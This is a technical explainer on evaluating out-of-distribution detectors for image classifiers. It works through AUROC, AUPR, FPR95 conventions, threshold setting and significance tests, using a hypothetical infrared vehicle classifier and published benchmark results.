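# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors: metrics, outlier datasets, theoretical limits and transfer to new sensors

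## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a trained classifier and flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can withhold the classifier's answer or pass the input to a person. Detectors are needed because most classifiers assume that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption and gives, as one example, a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but without a detector it will label it as some dish.

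The standard test for such detectors comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and began the practice of using existing datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still do this, and it causes much of the difficulty in judging a detector.

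### A classifier with ten answers

Take a hypothetical classifier for infrared images of vehicles. Its ten classes are car, van, pickup, bus, motorcycle, box lorry, tanker lorry, fire engine, tractor and excavator. For each image $x$ the network computes ten numbers called logits, $f_1(x)$ to $f_{10}(x)$, one per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

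The ten probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, and there is no eleventh for "none of these". Suppose a snowplough drives past the camera, and its image gets logits of 6 for box lorry, 2 for tractor and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probability for box lorry is then $e^6 / (e^6 + e^2 + 8)$, or about 0.96, so the system reports a box lorry with 96% confidence. That figure only compares box lorry with the other nine classes and doesn't measure whether any of the ten fits the image.

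Real classifiers also make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which magnifies small differences between logits. Even so, a randomly chosen digit image got a higher probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A detector only needs the probability to sort inputs, so it can still be useful even when it is badly misleading as a measure of confidence.

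### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score for every input and compares it with a threshold. Here a higher score always means that the input is more likely to be an outlier, and the detector rejects any input whose score is at or above the threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors for image classifiers, uses the same form. Every input is either known (from the distribution and classes of the training data) or an outlier (from somewhere else), and the detector either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

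| | Score below threshold: accept | Score at or above threshold: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Known input** | correct acceptance | false alarm |
| **Outlier** | miss | correct rejection |

The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of known inputs. If the vehicle system rejects 50 of 1,000 images of its own ten classes, its false-alarm rate is 5%. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of outliers. If the system accepts 60 of 200 images of snowploughs and other objects outside those classes, its miss rate is 30%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

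Accuracy alone does not show this trade-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when one group is far more common than the other, a detector can look accurate by always guessing the common group. If 99 of every 100 vehicles on a road belong to the ten classes, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

Developers commonly set the threshold using known inputs alone. They score a held-out set of vehicle images and put the threshold where about 95% of those images pass. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rightly count it as an advantage that the choice requires no outliers. However, this method fixes only the false-alarm rate. Measuring the miss rate at that threshold requires collecting outliers and counting how many pass.

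Two conventions vary between papers and cause much confusion. Many papers flip the sign of the score, so that known inputs score higher. Papers also differ on which group they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues use the term for outliers, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) uses it for known inputs, so a false positive is a miss. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

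Accepting an input is also different from classifying it correctly. If the system accepts a bus and calls it a van, the classifier has erred but the detector has not, because a bus is a known input. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat finding such errors as a separate task, called misclassification detection. The two tasks overlap in practice (Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score for both), and an operator may want both, but a test of one doesn't measure performance on the other.

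### Kinds of outlier

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. Yang and colleagues call the first semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, as with the snowplough. The second is covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed. Examples are a bus filmed on a hot afternoon, when the road is nearly as warm as the bodywork, and a bus filmed through a new lens that blurs the edges.

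Most researchers design detectors to catch semantic shift and hope that the classifier will cope with covariate shift. By this convention, the vehicle system should reject the snowplough and accept the low-contrast bus, but some users will want to draw the line elsewhere. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as a high-risk task in which a model may be expected to reject any image that departs from its training distribution, even if the image belongs to a familiar class.

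Outliers that are hard to tell from the known inputs are called near-OOD, and those that are easy to tell apart are called far-OOD. A snowplough would probably count as near to a lorry, because both have wheels, a cab and a hot engine at the front. A cow or a brick wall would count as far. The labels have no fixed definition across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues assign them by image content for some collections and by how poorly existing detectors perform for others, so a "near" outlier may look similar to the known inputs or may just be hard to detect.

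If outliers and known inputs had exactly the same distribution, no detector could do better than a coin flip, as Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observe in *ReAct*. Any performance figure is therefore specific to the detector, the known inputs and the outliers used in the test.

### What the common detectors measure

The detectors that matter most here are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without retraining it. Lu and colleagues contrast them with training-driven methods, which shape the network during training so that outliers are easier to detect later. Post-hoc detectors are popular because retraining a production model can cost too much.

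Two of them use only the logits.

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, measures how probable the top class is, and a low value marks an outlier.
- The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, measures how large the logits are overall, through the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, and a small total marks an outlier.

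The others use the activations that the network computes just before the logits. These activations, often called features, are a long list of numbers that represents the image.

- The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely known features spread in each direction.
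- The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) of Sun and colleagues measures the distance from an input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, with $k$ set to 50 in their tests on the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10.
- ReAct, from Sun, Guo and Li, caps unusually high activations before computing a score such as energy, because outliers tend to drive a few units very high.
- ASH, from Djurisic and colleagues, sets most of an input's activations to zero (up to 90% or so), in its stronger versions rescales or levels the rest, and then usually computes the energy score.

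ReAct and ASH are thus adjustments to the network's activations, and each still needs a score to go with it.

MSP and energy are computed from the same ten logits but can still disagree. Adding 6 to every logit of the snowplough leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between logits, but it increases the sum of exponentials about 400-fold. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from an unrelated collection. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the logarithms of the summed exponentials were 11.19 and 7.11. One pair is little evidence of how the scores differ on average, but it shows that MSP discards information about the overall level of the logits.

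### A standard evaluation, step by step

Nearly all published tests follow four steps described by Djurisic and colleagues. The evaluator trains a classifier on the known classes and freezes it, feeds it outliers, computes a score from its output, and measures how well the score distinguishes outliers from known inputs. Papers that compare detectors then average the results over several outlier sets and rank the detectors. The evaluator has choices to make at every step.

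To train the classifier, the evaluator picks a network architecture, a training procedure and a number of repeat runs. A post-hoc detector can use only the features the network learned, so the test results depend on these choices as well as on the detector. For the infrared system, the best detector for a small network that fits on the camera might well differ from the best one for a large network on a server.

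The known test set is usually a held-out part of the collection that supplied the training images, and the outliers come from other collections with no classes in common with it. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Djurisic and colleagues used four outlier sets, covering plants and animals, two kinds of scenery, and textures. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. Another method, common in work on open-set recognition, is to split a single collection by class. The vehicle classifier, for example, would be trained on eight of the collection's ten classes, and images from the other two would serve as outliers. The evaluator also decides how many outliers to include. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests, they made up about two thirds of the images,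 a proportion unlikely to occur in images from a road camera.

The Mahalanobis detector shows how much the first two steps can matter. In the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues, the measure is AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random known input, where 50% is chance. (The percentages below are rounded.)

| Classifier | Scenes (SUN) as outliers | Textures as outliers | Average over all four outlier sets |
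|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42% | 85% | 55% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86% | 33% | 71% |

Both rows use the same detector and outliers but different networks. With one network, the detector works on textures and fails on scenes, and with the other it does the reverse. Two of the four results on individual outlier sets are worse than chance, which can't be seen from either average.

Many detectors have settings that must be chosen using data. ReAct, for example, caps the network's activations. Sun and colleagues used images of random noise to choose the cap, setting it at the level that 90% of activations on known images stay below. With 95% of known inputs accepted, the detector then missed 31% of outliers on average on ImageNet, compared with 58% with no cap and 75% with a cap at the 65% level. Because a setting can matter this much, tuning on the test outliers will make a detector look better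 than it is. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier papers did this. Their protocol reserves separate outliers for validation, from classes absent from the test.

**Picking a metric.** The usual choices are AUROC, a related area called AUPR that depends on the proportion of outliers in the test, and an error rate at one fixed threshold. A careful evaluator also reports the classifier's accuracy on known inputs, since some detectors alter the network. With the 90% cap, ReAct's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. (A system can avoid the loss by classifying accepted inputs with the original activations.)

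Papers usually average a detector's scores across outlier sets with equal weight, regardless of each set's size or how likely its contents are to appear in use. Suppose one detector for the vehicle system has AUROCs of 62% on snowploughs, 97% on farm animals and 99% on household objects, for an average of 86%. A second detector with 80%, 85% and 87% averages 84%, so it ranks lower, but it is the better choice for a road where most of the unfamiliar objects are snowploughs.

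**Ranking.** The last choice is how large a difference must be to count. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, MSP ranked above the energy score on near-OOD outliers, with an average AUROC of 88.0% against 87.6%. The standard deviations over three training runs of the same network were about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively, which is too much variation for a 0.4-point gap to show which detector is better. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, they evaluated only one pretrained copy of each network, so those results have no standard deviations for judging whether a gap is meaningful.

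## AUROC and AUPR: how well scores separate known inputs from outliers

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is usually the main metric reported for an out-of-distribution detector. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviewed the metrics in use and found no paper that left it out. The easiest way to compute AUROC is to count pairs, which doesn't require constructing the curve.

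### Computing AUROC by hand

Suppose the vehicle system's detector gives five known vehicles scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and four outliers scores of 5, 6, 7 and 9. The AUROC is the fraction of the 20 possible pairs of a known image and an outlier in which the outlier has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. The outliers at 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than four known images, and the outlier at 9 scores higher than all five. That makes 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 correctly ordered pairs out of 20, so the AUROC is 0.85, which most papers print as 85%.

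To draw the ROC curve from the same scores, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and plots the results, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of outliers rejected (one minus the miss rate) on the vertical axis.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| above 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
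| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.2, the curve has a height of 0.25, which gives an area of 0.05. From 0.2 to 1, its height is 1, which gives 0.80. The total is again 0.85. The two methods agree because each known image contributes a strip one fifth wide, whose height is the share of outliers that score above that image, so adding up the strips gives the share of correct pairs. A detector that assigns scores at random has a curve along the diagonal, so the chance level is 0.5.

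### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the top outlier's score from 9 to 900 leaves the AUROC at 0.85, even though that outlier is now much easier to tell apart from known inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider this a defect. They simulated detectors with the same perfect AUROC, one with a wide gap between the scores of known inputs and outliers and another with almost no gap. A slightly misplaced threshold would do much more harm when the gap is narrow.

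Their proposed remedy, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is the average of the areas under the false-alarm and miss rates when each is plotted against the threshold, so lower is better. AUTC reversed the AUROC ranking when they tested two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) but the worse AUTC (33.6% against 26.4%). However, AUTC needs scores between 0 and 1, and it changes if someone stretches or squeezes the scale, as they acknowledge. The energy score has no fixed range, so its AUTC would depend partly on how the evaluator rescaled it.

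AUROC also does not show where to put the threshold, and two detectors with equal AUROC can make very different errors once an operator has picked a threshold. It does not depend on the base rate either. If the test had fifty known images, ten at each of the five scores, 170 of 200 pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would still be 0.85. Finally, AUROC does not reflect how serious each error is. A missed snowplough might cause an accident while a false alarm on a bus wastes a minute of someone's time, but the pair count gives them equal weight.

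Most of these properties are also reasons to use AUROC. The developer of a general-purpose detector doesn't know how often outliers will appear on someone else's road, or how serious a miss will be there. AUROC can be computed without either figure, so two laboratories with the same scores will always report the same number. Even Hand (2009), AUROC's best-known critic, lists this objectivity among its merits in *Measuring classifier performance*.

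### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's argument starts from costs. Suppose that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and that the detector's scores are accurate probabilities that an input is an outlier. The cheapest policy is to reject every input with a probability above 0.1. If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off moves to 0.5. Every cost ratio therefore has its own best threshold, and an evaluator who doesn't know the costs can average the smallest achievable loss over many ratios. One such average turns out to be AUROC in disguise. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, write it as

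$$\text{average loss} = 2\,\pi_0\,\pi_1\,(1 - \text{AUROC})$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of the two classes, here known inputs and outliers.

The formula holds only if each threshold is weighted by how often the detector's own scores fall there. For a detector whose probabilities cluster around 0.1, the average mostly reflects situations where misses cost nine times as much as false alarms. For one whose probabilities cluster around 0.5, it mostly reflects equal costs. But the cost of letting a snowplough through can't depend on which detector the operator installed. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. His H measure instead uses one distribution of costs for every classifier.

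Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand gets this result by assuming that operators always find the best threshold. They call that overly optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test input, independently of costs, and treat every balance between the two kinds of error as equally likely. With continuous scores, the expected loss is then $(1 - \text{AUROC})/2 + 1/4$. This is the same function for every detector, so the incoherence goes away. (The extra quarter is the price of random thresholds, which even a perfect detector pays.)

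Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the derivation but dispute its premise. Someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would never consider flagging 90% of the population, yet AUROC gives such thresholds as much weight as sensible ones. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...* (2013), they had already shown that the incoherence arises even without considering costs, as soon as one averages the proportion of correct decisions over probability cut-offs. They also found that it disappears in screening when the operator fixes the share of cases to investigate, because the cut-off should then differ between classifiers. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the H measure's distributional assumptions as arbitrary, but also finds AUROC of limited value for evaluating classifiers.

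Out-of-distribution detection looks more like screening than like Hand's original problem. Developers seldom convert scores into probabilities of being an outlier, which would require knowing the base rate. They usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of known inputs passes. In this setting, AUROC can be read as the average share of outliers rejected across false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The weights in this average are the same for every detector, so the charge of incoherence mostly does not apply.

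The complaint about unrealistic thresholds still holds, though. Half the width of the ROC curve lies at false-alarm rates above 50%, which are too high for a road camera. If two curves cross, the detector with the larger area can be worse over the whole range that matters. Hand expects crossings to be common, and cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best throughout. It is therefore worth looking at the curves or computing the area over a restricted range of false-alarm rates.

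### Precision, recall and AUPR

Papers usually report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, alongside AUROC. With outliers as the positive class, recall is the share of outliers that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers. At a threshold of 5, the detector in the nine-image test rejects all four outliers and the known image that scored 8, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 4/5.

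One simple way to compute the area is average precision, which averages the precision at each outlier's score. Going down from the top, the precision is 1 at the outlier scoring 9, 2/3 at 7, 3/4 at 6 and 4/5 at 5, for an average of 0.80. With known inputs as the positive class, the evaluator starts from the lowest score instead. The first four images are all known, with a precision of 1, and the fifth known image comes after three outliers, with a precision of 5/8, for an average of 0.93. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the first version AUPR-out and the second AUPR-in, and note that some researchers don't report which class they treated as positive. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC if the evaluator also reverses the scores.

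The class proportions matter just as much. The second row below again uses ten known images at each of the five scores. The brackets give the level for a random detector.

| Test | AUROC | AUPR-out | AUPR-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 known, 4 outliers | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.93 (0.56) |
| 50 known, 4 outliers | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.07) | 0.99 (0.93) |

The detector orders the images equally well in both rows, but AUPR-out nearly halves. AUPR-in rises to a value that looks excellent but is close to what a random detector would score.

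The bracketed values for AUPR are simply the positive class's share of the test. A random detector rejects known inputs and outliers at equal rates, so the inputs it rejects have the same mix as the test itself, whatever the threshold. A theorem by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, leads to the same conclusion. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn outlier, $a(t)$ the false-alarm rate at that threshold, $r(t)$ the share of all inputs rejected there, and $\pi_0$ the share of known inputs. Then

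$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[a(t)], \qquad \text{AUPR-out} = 1 - \pi_0\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{a(t)}{r(t)}\right]$$

For a random detector $a(t)$ equals $r(t)$, the ratio is 1, and AUPR-out comes to $1 - \pi_0$, which is the outliers' share. (In a very small test the match is only approximate.)

This makes AUPR hard to compare across outlier sets, because benchmark designers rarely choose set sizes to reflect how common outliers are in practice. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors on 45,000 known images. One of their outlier sets, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, so a random detector would get an AUPR-out of 49,000/94,000, or about 0.52. Another, NINCO, has 5,879 images, so a random detector would get about 0.12. An AUPR-out of 0.60 would therefore be slightly better than random on SSB-hard but about five times the random score on NINCO.

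### The dispute over class imbalance

Many researchers recommend AUPR because it depends on class proportions. They argue that when outliers are rare, AUROC overstates a detector's performance and AUPR measures it accurately. McDermott and colleagues dispute this. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, 167 of which cited nothing to support it.

Apart from the constant $\pi_0$, the formulas for the two metrics differ only in that AUPR-out divides by $r(t)$. Because $r(t)$ is small at high thresholds, AUPR-out counts a false alarm near the top of the ranking more heavily than one lower down. If the images at 4 and 5 in the nine-image test trade places, so that a known image scores 5 and an outlier 4, the AUROC falls to 0.80 and AUPR-out to 0.77. Two neighbouring pairs are then in the wrong order, one at scores 4 and 5 and the other at 7 and 8. Correcting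 either pair brings the AUROC back to 0.85, but AUPR-out rises to 0.80 if the lower pair is corrected and to 0.85 if the upper pair is. McDermott and colleagues prove that, however rare the positives are, correcting any such pair raises the AUROC by the same amount, while AUPR rises more for pairs with higher scores.

They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on which errors matter. They recommend AUPR where false positives are expensive and people examine only the highest-scoring items, as when chemists pick a few candidate molecules for costly trials. AUROC suits comparisons with no particular use in mind, and cases where misses are the main worry, because missed outliers are the ones with low scores.

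They also warn that AUPR can favour groups with more positives. For the vehicle detector, the groups might be two camera sites, one of which sees more snowploughs because it is near a depot. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPR helped mainly the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups. The evidence from four real public datasets is weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar positive rates.

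Papers published since then disagree about AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling it misleading and warns against confusing rare classes with costly errors. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cites McDermott and colleagues as its reason for focusing on AUROC. By contrast, *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the older view that abundant normal samples can dominate AUROC. This is hard to accept as a claim about AUROC's numerical value, which did not change when the known images were multiplied by ten in the example above.

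*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) makes a better argument. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, even a small false-positive rate can fill the list of detections with mistakes, and a high AUROC does not rule this out. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which covers methods that predict missing connections in networks, compared AUROC with AUPR at a 1:10 class ratio. On many datasets the two metrics gave substantially different rankings of the best methods, but the comparison does not establish which ranking to trust.

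For comparing detectors on a benchmark, McDermott and colleagues have the stronger case, because a benchmark has no operator and no consequences for errors. The worry about false alarms is justified, but a benchmark's AUPR doesn't address it, because it applies only to the benchmark's mix of inputs. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate has a precision of 93% when half the inputs are outliers, but only 12% when 1 in 100 is. An operator who knows roughly how common outliers will be can calculate precision from the two error rates, which is more informative than an AUPR computed for a different proportion of outliers.

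### How uncertain an AUROC is

A shortage of outliers doesn't push AUROC up or down on average, but it does make the estimate noisy. Hanley and McNeil (1982) used the link between AUROC and the Wilcoxon statistic, which counts ordered pairs in the same way, to derive a quick formula for its standard error. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_o$ outliers and $n_k$ known inputs, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_o - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_k - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_o\, n_k}}$$

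with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The two $Q$ terms are needed because pairs that share an image are not independent. $Q_2$, as the statistics software company GraphPad explains in medical terms, approximates the probability that one random patient scores above two random controls. Here that means one outlier above two known inputs. $Q_1$ is the counterpart for two outliers that both score above one known input.

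Suppose the vehicle team measures an AUROC of 0.90 on 500 known images and 50 outliers. Then $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and $A^2$ is 0.81. The three terms in the numerator are 0.09, 0.40 and 21.27. Dividing their sum by 25,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0295. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 outliers. Increasing the known images from 500 to 5,000 would barely reduce the standard error, from 0.0295 to 0.0292. Increasing the outliers to 500 while keeping 500 known images would reduce it to 0.010. Known images are usually easier to collect than outliers, so the size of the outlier set will normally limit a test's precision.

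Published detectors often differ by less than this. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results for the full ImageNet, eight post-hoc detectors have average AUROCs between 75.9% and 78.2%. The benchmark is large enough to resolve some of these differences. At an AUROC of 77%, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on NINCO and less than 0.2 on SSB-hard. A test with 50 outliers could not reliably reproduce the order of those eight detectors.

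The formula accounts only for the random selection of test images, not for variation between training runs, which can be larger. In the same benchmark, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC over three runs on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.2 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

### Comparing two detectors on the same images

If the vehicle team tested two detectors on separate sets of images, each with a standard error of 0.0295, the difference between their AUROCs would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0295$, or about 0.042. The gap would have to exceed 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Teams normally run both detectors on the same images, however, and then the errors partly cancel. A snowplough that is half hidden by rain will probably get a low score from both, which lowers both AUROCs and has less effect on the difference. *A method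 of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) showed how to take account of this correlation. With equal standard errors and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two areas, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, this comes to 0.013, and a gap of about 2.6 points is enough.

The test that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988 estimates the correlation directly from the scores, without assuming a shape for their distributions. It gives each outlier the share of known images that it outscores. In the nine-image test, the outliers at 5, 6 and 7 get 0.8 and the one at 9 gets 1, and the average is the AUROC, 0.85. Each known image likewise gets the share of outliers that outscore it. With two detectors, every image has two such values, and the test calculates the uncertainty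 in the AUROC gap from how much their difference varies across images. If the detectors do badly on the same images, the differences vary little and a small gap can be significant. Stata's *roctab* command uses DeLong's standard error by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's as an option.

Resampling is an alternative that also works for AUPR. The evaluator draws many random samples with replacement from the test images and computes both detectors' results on each sample. In the retinal study mentioned above, the researchers used the same 100 samples for both models, which keeps the comparison paired. Either method needs every image's score from both detectors, so a reader with only two published AUROCs can't use either one.

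## Error rates at a fixed threshold

AUROC and AUPR combine results from every possible threshold, but an operator has to run the detector at one. Most papers therefore also report an error rate at a single threshold, usually the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). The true positive rate is the share of positive inputs that the detector labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negative inputs that it labels positive. The meaning of FPR95 therefore depends on which group a paper calls positive.

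### Two quantities called FPR95

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat known inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, and report the share of outliers it also accepts, which is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues instead treat outliers as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector rejects 95% of outliers, and their FPR95 is the share of known inputs it also rejects, which is the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate.

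The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same scores. In the nine-image example, the known vehicles scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 and the outliers 5, 6, 7 and 9. Accepting at least 95% of the five known images means accepting all five, so the threshold must be above 8. The detector then misses three of the four outliers, so FPR95 is 75%. Under the other definition, rejecting at least 95% of the outliers means rejecting all four, so the threshold drops to 5. The detector then falsely rejects one of the five known vehicles, the one that scored 8, so FPR95 is 20%.

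The choice of convention can also change which detector looks better. Suppose detectors A and B both give known vehicles normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For outliers, A's scores have mean 1.265 and standard deviation 1, and B's have mean 2 and standard deviation 2.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 65% | 43% |
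| False-alarm rate at 5% misses | 65% | 90% |

For the middle row, both detectors have a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of known vehicles exceed. Detector B does better there because its outlier scores spread widely and many of them are very high. But the same spread produces some very low scores. To catch 95% of its outliers, B needs a threshold of −1.29, and 90% of known vehicles score higher than that. A needs only −0.38. (Random scores would give 95% in both of the lower rows.)

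For most systems, the miss rate at 5% false alarms is more useful than the false-alarm rate at 5% misses, because developers can set its threshold without any outliers and use the same threshold for every outlier set in a benchmark. The false-alarm rate at 5% misses requires a new threshold for each set, so an average over several sets combines results from different thresholds, whereas an operator can use only one at a time. It does suit an operator who must keep misses below a fixed limit, provided that the test outliers resemble those that turn up later.

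Software libraries also differ in which class they treat as positive. The Python library `detectors` labels known inputs 1 and outliers 0 before it computes FPR95, so it returns a miss rate. `pytorch-ood` treats outliers as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), so it returns a false-alarm rate. `torch-uncertainty` requires the user to state the positive class. To check which quantity a function computes, a user can run it on a few thousand random scores drawn the same way as detector B's and see whether the result is near 43% or near 90%.

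Notation that names the class each rate refers to would prevent the problem. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (Averly, 2023) uses FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for inputs with a semantic shift.

### What a fixed threshold adds to AUROC

AUROC and the miss rate at 5% false alarms disagree sharply in some results from Liang and colleagues, who compared the MSP baseline with their own detector, ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a large number called the temperature, alters the image slightly to raise the top softmax probability, and then uses that probability as its score. On a Wide ResNet trained on the 100-class photograph collection CIFAR-100, with random Gaussian noise as the outliers, MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% but missed 99.2% of the noise images at 5% false alarms. Random scoring would have missed about 95%. Most noise images must have scored lower than a typical photograph,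 but hardly any scored below the lowest-scoring 5% of photographs.

The miss rate can also change a lot when AUROC changes little. With the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10 and shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, ODIN reduced the miss rate from 45.6% to 25.5% but raised AUROC only from 91.0% to 92.1%. The comparison somewhat favours ODIN because Liang and colleagues tuned its temperature and the size of its image changes on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set to minimise this same miss rate.

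The ODIN paper also reports a "detection error", the average of the false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold where the false-alarm rate is 5%. Because the false-alarm rate is fixed, the detection error adds no information to the miss rate. ODIN missed 4.3% of cropped Tiny ImageNet images on a DenseNet network, so its detection error was half of 5% plus half of 4.3%, or about 4.7%. A detector that missed nothing would still have a detection error of 2.5%, because half of the 5% false-alarm rate is always included.

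DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, also use the term "detection error", but for the lowest average of the two error rates at any threshold. Detector A's detection error would be 35% by Liang and colleagues' definition and 26% by DeVries and Taylor's. Both definitions weight the two error rates equally, which is appropriate only for particular base rates and relative severities of the two errors.

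### Setting a threshold from known inputs alone

Suppose the vehicle team has 1,000 held-out images of the ten known classes. It sets the threshold at the 50th highest score, so the detector rejects 50 of the 1,000. If there are no ties and the next known vehicle comes from the same conditions, the chance that the detector rejects it is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

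The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 1,000 images that the team might have drawn. For the set it drew, the long-run rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 200 images, the range widens to about 2% to 8%. These ranges assume that the images are independent, and fifty consecutive frames of one bus provide little more information than a single frame.

The images used to set the threshold must also be excluded from training. A network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones, so the training images' outlier scores tend to be too low. A threshold based on those scores would reject more than 5% of new images of known vehicles.

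A detector with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can also reject almost every image of one class. If 20 of the 1,000 images show excavators, the 50 false alarms could include all 20. The false alarm rate at a site with many excavators would then be far above 5%. The team could find such a class by using its existing labels to count false alarms separately for each class.

DeVries and Taylor train a network with an extra output for confidence. During training, the network can receive hints towards the correct label in exchange for a penalty, so it learns to output low confidence on images it would probably misclassify. They warn that a small change in the threshold can sometimes greatly affect a detector's quality. To choose the threshold without collecting outliers, they propose using known images that the classifier gets wrong as stand-ins for outliers.

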